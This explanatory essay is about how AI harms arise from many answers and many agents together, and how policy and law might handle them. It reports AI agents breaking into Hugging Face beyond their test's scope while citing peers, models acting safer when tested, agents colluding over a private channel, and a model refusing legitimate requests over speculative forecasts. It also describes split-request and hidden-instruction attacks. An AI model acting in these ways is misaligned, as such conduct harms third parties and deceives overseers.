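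Scoring answers one at a time misses harm that comes from several answers combined. A person who wants dangerous instructions can divide the request into parts that each look harmless. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites tests in which attackers did this over many turns of a conversation, and recommends judging whole conversations.

Whether even a single answer is harmful may depend on facts the model does not have. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay on the website of computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people with bad intentions can use a model without revealing the context. When a model writes a polite email about a late parcel, it has no information about whether the sender will link to a courier or to a fraudulent website.

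Test scores can be misleading too, because a high score may overstate how safely a model behaves outside the test. Großmann cites an experiment by Katharina Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of how safety tests work refused harmful requests more often in such tests.

### The policy

Different librarians can make different decisions about whether to help a reader, but copies of an AI model are much less independent. Two people who send the same request may get different wording, because the wording is partly random, but the copies usually make the same decision about whether to help. A choice about one request is therefore in effect a choice about everyone who sends it.

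In its constitution, a January 2026 document on how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine all the people who might plausibly send a message and to consider which way of responding would be best overall. Under this approach, some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are worth answering even if most senders mean badly, because they could do little harm with it. Anthropic also notes that because copies of a model make highly correlated choices, consistent mistakes compound.

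OpenAI used similar reasoning in the first version of its Model Spec (May 2024), which describes how its models should behave. The model should refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting, but if a user asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, it should explain them, because many people who ask this have innocent reasons, such as running a shop. A thief could exploit the explanation, but OpenAI held that the thief would then be at fault.

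Copies of an AI respond alike because they had the same training, not because one copy's answer causes the others to give the same one. The policy is therefore most clearly the developer's choice, since the developer can change how every copy responds.

### A million people and one question

An invented example shows how to weigh a policy. A million people ask a model how a common type of lock works. Ten of them want to break into someone's property, and the model can't distinguish them from the rest. A full answer is worth £1 to each honest person, and each burglar would use it to do £h of damage.

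Answering everyone brings honest people £999,990 but lets 10 burglars do damage of h each, so it is worthwhile only if h is less than £99,999. If h is £10,000, refusing everyone would prevent £100,000 of damage but cost honest people about £1 million. It would also turn away 99,999 honest people for every burglar.

The model could also give a partial answer, such as explaining how the lock works without describing its weaknesses. Suppose this keeps 90 per cent of the value for honest people and halves the damage.

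| Damage per misuse | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | +£900,000 | +£850,000 | 0 |
| £150,000 | −£500,000 | +£150,000 | 0 |
| £1 million | −£9.0 million | −£4.1 million | 0 |

With these figures, the partial answer is best when each misuse does between about £20,000 and £180,000 of damage. It still leaves honest people worse off than a full answer would. Großmann cites a result by Ida Mattsson and colleagues that explains why this is hard to avoid. In their model, if an AI cannot tell well-meaning users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the well-meaning users also helps the malicious ones.

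The break-even figure depends on what else people can find and on who is asking. If nine of the ten burglars could learn the same thing from a library book, refusing would prevent only one burglary, and the figure would rise to about £1 million. It would also rise on a service for professional locksmiths, where fewer users have bad intentions. This calculation counts a pound of damage to a victim as equal to a pound of benefit to someone else, and people who think victims deserve more protection would set the figure lower.

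Someone who considered only one request could reach the same result. The chance that the sender is a burglar is 1 in 100,000. If a burglar would do £150,000 of damage, a full answer causes £1.50 of damage on average and brings £1 of benefit. Thinking about a million people doesn't change the arithmetic, but it makes it harder to treat a chance of 1 in 100,000 as zero.

The two methods agree because the example assumes that effects add up. On that assumption, a rise in the number of users doesn't change the verdict either, as long as the share of burglars stays the same. With ten million people and 100 burglars, the benefits and the damage are both ten times as large, so the break-even figure is still about £100,000. If word spreads faster among burglars, the figure falls. With two million people and 100 burglars, it is about £20,000.

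This also limits the force of Großmann's warning that even a very small failure rate leads to many failures when people use a system millions of times. A model that fails once in a million requests would fail about 1,000 times in a billion. But the benefits would be larger too, so the number of failures does not by itself show that the model does more harm than good. The warning is stronger when the damage is irreversible or when one failure can spread to other systems, as Großmann fears it might if an AI could copy itself.

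The sum also misses interaction, as the appeals office shows. Suppose the office can decide 500 appeals a week, and drivers go from sending 400 to 600 because AI makes appeals easier to write. Each week, the first 100 extra appeals cause no backlog, but the next 100 do. After a year, 5,200 appeals are waiting, more than ten weeks' work. None of these drivers meant harm, so counting malicious users would give a total harm of zero.

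In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2026) argue that widespread use of AI can do this kind of damage to institutions by increasing the scale, speed and opacity of what they do until they no longer work properly. They think a society could then lose some of its ability to work out what it wants and act on it, even with current AI. As Großmann summarises one of their points, people could always send hundreds of comments, applications or legal filings, but the time and money involved kept the numbers low. This mechanism is plausible, but how often it will overwhelm institutions depends on their capacity and how quickly they respond.

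### Acts that seem too small to matter

Each driver could say that one more letter makes no noticeable difference to the queue. Derek Parfit considered an extreme version of this excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns up the victim's machine in a thousand tiny steps. No step is noticeable, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method so that each presses a button that turns up all thousand machines by one step. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse.

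Parfit thought that these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly, because each knowingly takes part in a set of acts that together cause great suffering. Another possible reply is that unnoticeable effects count. If each torturer causes a thousandth of the pain felt by each of a thousand victims, he causes as much pain in total as one victim suffers.

Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that acts of this kind have a small chance of making a large difference. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens after every 25 sales. A customer who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so each purchase adds an average of one chicken to the butcher's orders. Kagan thought there must be a threshold in the torturers' case too. If someone asks a victim after every step how much it hurts, the answer eventually changes from "hardly at all" to "unbearably", so it must change at some step.

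Julia Nefsky replied that a change in the victim's answer does not prove that the pain got worse at that step. Words like "unbearable" have vague boundaries. A man who is losing his hair may start to call himself bald on a particular day, but the hair he lost that morning did not make him bald. If no single step makes the pain worse, pressing the button has no chance of triggering an increase in pain, and Kagan's calculation cannot explain why pressing it is wrong.

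Kagan's argument works well for the appeals office, because once the office is full, each further letter delays someone. Nefsky's objection is more serious for gradual losses, such as stories becoming more alike, where it may be impossible to say which story made the difference.

A developer with many users can't use the torturers' excuse so easily, because one decision determines how all the copies respond, as if one person pressed all thousand buttons. If an assistant wastes one second for each of 100 million people, together they lose more than three years, and a single change to the model could save that time. The excuse becomes more tempting when several companies offer similar models, since each can say that its users would get the same answer elsewhere.

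Universalisation means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone in the same position did the same, without first working out how much difference the one act makes. In 2020 Sydney Levine and colleagues reported that people reason this way about some shared resources. In their example, the catch on a lake would collapse if too many people used a powerful new fishing hook. People were less willing to approve of one person using the hook when many others wanted to, even if those others did not use it.

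For copies of the same model, this test describes something close to what happens. But the result depends on how we describe the act. If every doctor became a farmer, many patients would die, yet a doctor may surely take up farming. The same reply from an AI might count as "answering questions about chemistry", which passes the test, or as "answering questions about making nerve gas", which fails it. If a policy of refusal covers too many requests, honest people lose useful help, and if it covers too few, people who mean harm can rephrase theirs to avoid it.

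### Does alignment carry over from one level to the next?

Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose". A group of models may fail a standard that each of its members meets, and even a group that meets the standard may cause harm when it deals with people, institutions and other groups. Someone therefore has to check again at each level. Some researchers suggest training a whole group to behave well, which would help, but Großmann thinks it would only move the problem up a level.

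His evidence includes the studies in which groups of agents adopted opinions their members did not favour by default, and in which organisations of agents behaved less ethically than single agents. He also cites an experiment in which Mason Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and a private channel. The channel could lead the agents to pursue conflicting goals and do worse as a group, even though nobody told them to collude. Tanav Singh Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents interacted could substantially alter the group's decision, even with the same models and instructions.

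Großmann acknowledges that these studies define alignment differently and that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies therefore do not show what perfectly aligned agents would do.

Suppose each of the ten herders on Hardin's pasture has an AI agent that manages their cows and is completely loyal to its owner. Each agent would keep about nine cows, which leaves every owner worse off than if all the agents had kept five. If each agent instead aimed for the highest total value of all the herds, the agents could settle on five cows each, provided each knew how many the others kept.

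Whether alignment carries over therefore depends on what the agents are aligned with. Großmann is right about agents that serve only their own users, and companies have an obvious reason to sell such agents. Agents that served everyone would avoid this particular trap but would need much more information. They might also be unpopular with customers, because a herder whose agent holds back while other herders' agents do not will lose money.

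*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, gives a similar example. A hundred fishing boats set out, and a voice on the radio warns of whales. Ninety boats turn back and earn nothing, while the other ten carry on and return with a catch. The next time, fewer captains may turn back. Testing each captain's behaviour would show that 90 per cent had behaved well, but not that the situation rewards the other 10 per cent.

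Bariach and Law give two reasons why it isn't enough to align agents individually. Aligned agents may not add up to an aligned group, and in practice some agents will not be aligned. Their boat example illustrates only competition from badly behaved agents, since the trouble starts with captains who ignore the warning. Either reason supports their main recommendation, which is to invest as seriously in the rules and incentives that govern how agents deal with one another as in training safe agents. They still regard that training as essential. Human captains may fear a fine or a bad reputation, but AI agents so far face little equivalent.

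An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate an agent's own failings from the influence of its group. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and called the break-in a misalignment incident. According to Großmann, one agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but that its peers were doing it, so it should continue. This looks like conformity, but the agent also wrote that the task was otherwise impossible, so it might have attacked the company even without peers.

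### Should a model try to predict its effect on society?

Even if aggregate effects matter, a model should not necessarily consider them each time it answers. A model writing one letter cannot tell how long the appeals office's queue is, how many letters other models have written or whether the office is about to hire more staff. It might refuse to help because it predicts a backlog that never arises.

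Some evidence suggests that models handle social harm poorly. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well 15 models apply abstract human rights to the circumstances of people's lives. For 11 of them, social harm was the lowest of six scores. No model scored above 3.07 on it, although the best reached 4.41 on comprehension and 4.76 on tone. More capable models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on average for harm. These scores measure the quality of answers rather than of forecasts about society, but they give little reason to trust a model with forecasting, which is harder.

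People are not necessarily good at such forecasts either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* argues that sweeping visions of how AI will transform society are more likely to confuse intelligent readers than to guide public action. A second worry is that the word "safety" has become too broad. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that people now apply it to milder harms, and to entirely new kinds of harm, than safety science does. Calling a model unsafe conveys little information if both a dull website and a poisoning count as safety failures.

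Acting on an uncertain forecast can also be unfair. If models refused to write appeals to protect the office, drivers with a good case would lose help unless they could pay a lawyer. Refusing to help people for their own good, for example because they ought to practise writing, is paternalistic. Preventing harm to others is easier to justify, but if a few companies decide what is good for society and build that judgement into their models, they gain power that nobody voted to give them.

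Narayanan and Kapoor offer an alternative in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They think AI will change society much as electricity and the internet did, gradually and through the decisions of people and institutions. They would therefore rather make society more resilient than rely mainly on controls within models. On this view, the appeals office, which knows how long its queue is, should deal with its own backlog. It could hire staff, limit repeat appeals or issue fewer doubtful fines.

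Großmann agrees that people and institutions shape the effects of AI, but adds that institutions also adapt to new capabilities and incentives, which can create new risks. For example, the office might buy an AI system that rejects most appeals automatically. Drivers might then send more and longer letters, until the office needed another system to read them. Institutions can also be slow. If the office takes a year to hire more staff, more than 5,000 appeals will be waiting by then.

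In a case like this, institutions seem better placed than models to decide what to do, but they need help from developers, who can see how many appeals their models write. A developer could warn the office about a sudden rise without refusing any requests. A model can also reduce some aggregate harms itself. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be careful about nudging people towards its own views because it talks to so many of them at once. A model could offer a wider range of slogans when someone asks for one. Both measures have little downside for users, who still get an answer, and neither depends on an ambitious forecast.

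### Testing and regulating aggregate effects

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, recommend assessing systemic effects at the macro level, against the goals of the whole system of people and machines. For the appeals office, this could mean measuring how long drivers wait and how many get a fair decision, separately from how well each letter is written.

Engineers who study accidents have long taken a similar approach. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026; AUC is a common measure of how well a model classifies things) applies lessons from past disasters to AI. It criticises AI safety research for focusing on better components, such as more reliable models, and argues that safety also depends on the organisations and incentives around them.

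Kasneci and Kasneci propose examining five layers of any system that uses AI. The right-hand column applies their framework to the parking appeals.

| Layer | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Whether people can tell what is known and how well it is supported | Does the driver see which regulation the letter relies on? |
| Control | Whether permissions hold under attack | Could hidden text in a document make the model send a letter without approval? |
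| Time | Whether the system stays safe across sessions and updates | Do false details from an old appeal turn up in a new one? |
| Organisation | Whether people can still check and overrule the system | Do staff have time to read the letters? |
| Wider environment | Whether sources of information remain reliable | Do invented laws spread to websites that later models learn from? |

They warn that a change can improve one layer and weaken another. Letting a model look up documents may make its letters more accurate but also expose it to instructions hidden in those documents. The framework is useful as a checklist, though it doesn't specify how to weight the layers. It also wouldn't settle who should act if every layer within one company were sound and the harm came from several companies' models together.

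Simulation can explore problems of this kind before they happen. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) criticises regulators for treating risk as a fixed attribute of an AI system, when it also depends on how people use the system and respond to the rules. Paz recommends simulating a rule before introducing it, monitoring what happens and revising it. If the office limited each account to one appeal, for instance, some drivers might open more accounts. A simulation could reveal this loophole, but its estimate of how many drivers would use it would depend on the programmers' assumptions about drivers.

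Tests of AI agents could also include the rules. Großmann describes a proposal by Van Truong and colleagues to test whether rules, monitoring and penalties stop agents from overusing shared computing power or memory, and whether the system recovers after a failure. Ostrom found similar features in commons that lasted.

Monitoring after release is less speculative, but rising waiting times alone do not prove that AI is responsible. The cause would be easier to identify if a developer offered an appeals assistant in some cities before others, because researchers could then compare the changes in waiting times. The best evidence on pricing software similarly came from German petrol stations that had adopted it at different times. The comparison would be less useful if drivers in the other cities used a rival's model, and no developer can see everything that its rivals' models write.

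So far, the law only partly addresses aggregate effects. In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) credits the EU AI Act with laying important groundwork but stresses that a well-aligned model can still cause harm in an institution with weak oversight or conflicting incentives. The Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most powerful general-purpose AI models and could spread widely enough to have a significant impact on the European market or on society. In banking, the term means the risk that many institutions fail together.

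The Act therefore assigns this kind of systemic risk to individual models. It presumes that a model is powerful enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds, including how many people use them. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These duties make sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but they would not cover a hundred small pricing programs that together keep fuel expensive, because none of them would qualify.

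The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and these also mostly require assessing one system at a time. But one provision will, once the rules apply, require suppliers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. A supplier of hiring software could comply by checking only how its product works with a customer's other software, without finding out whether the same applicants are failing every employer's test.

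Those people would have difficulty getting the harm corrected. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) thinks the question of whether a single model behaves well still matters but is "the wrong size" for a world in which agents from many companies interact. He asks whether someone harmed by the combined result could reach anyone with the authority to correct it. An applicant rejected by ten employers can ask each to look again, but each can reconsider only its own decision.
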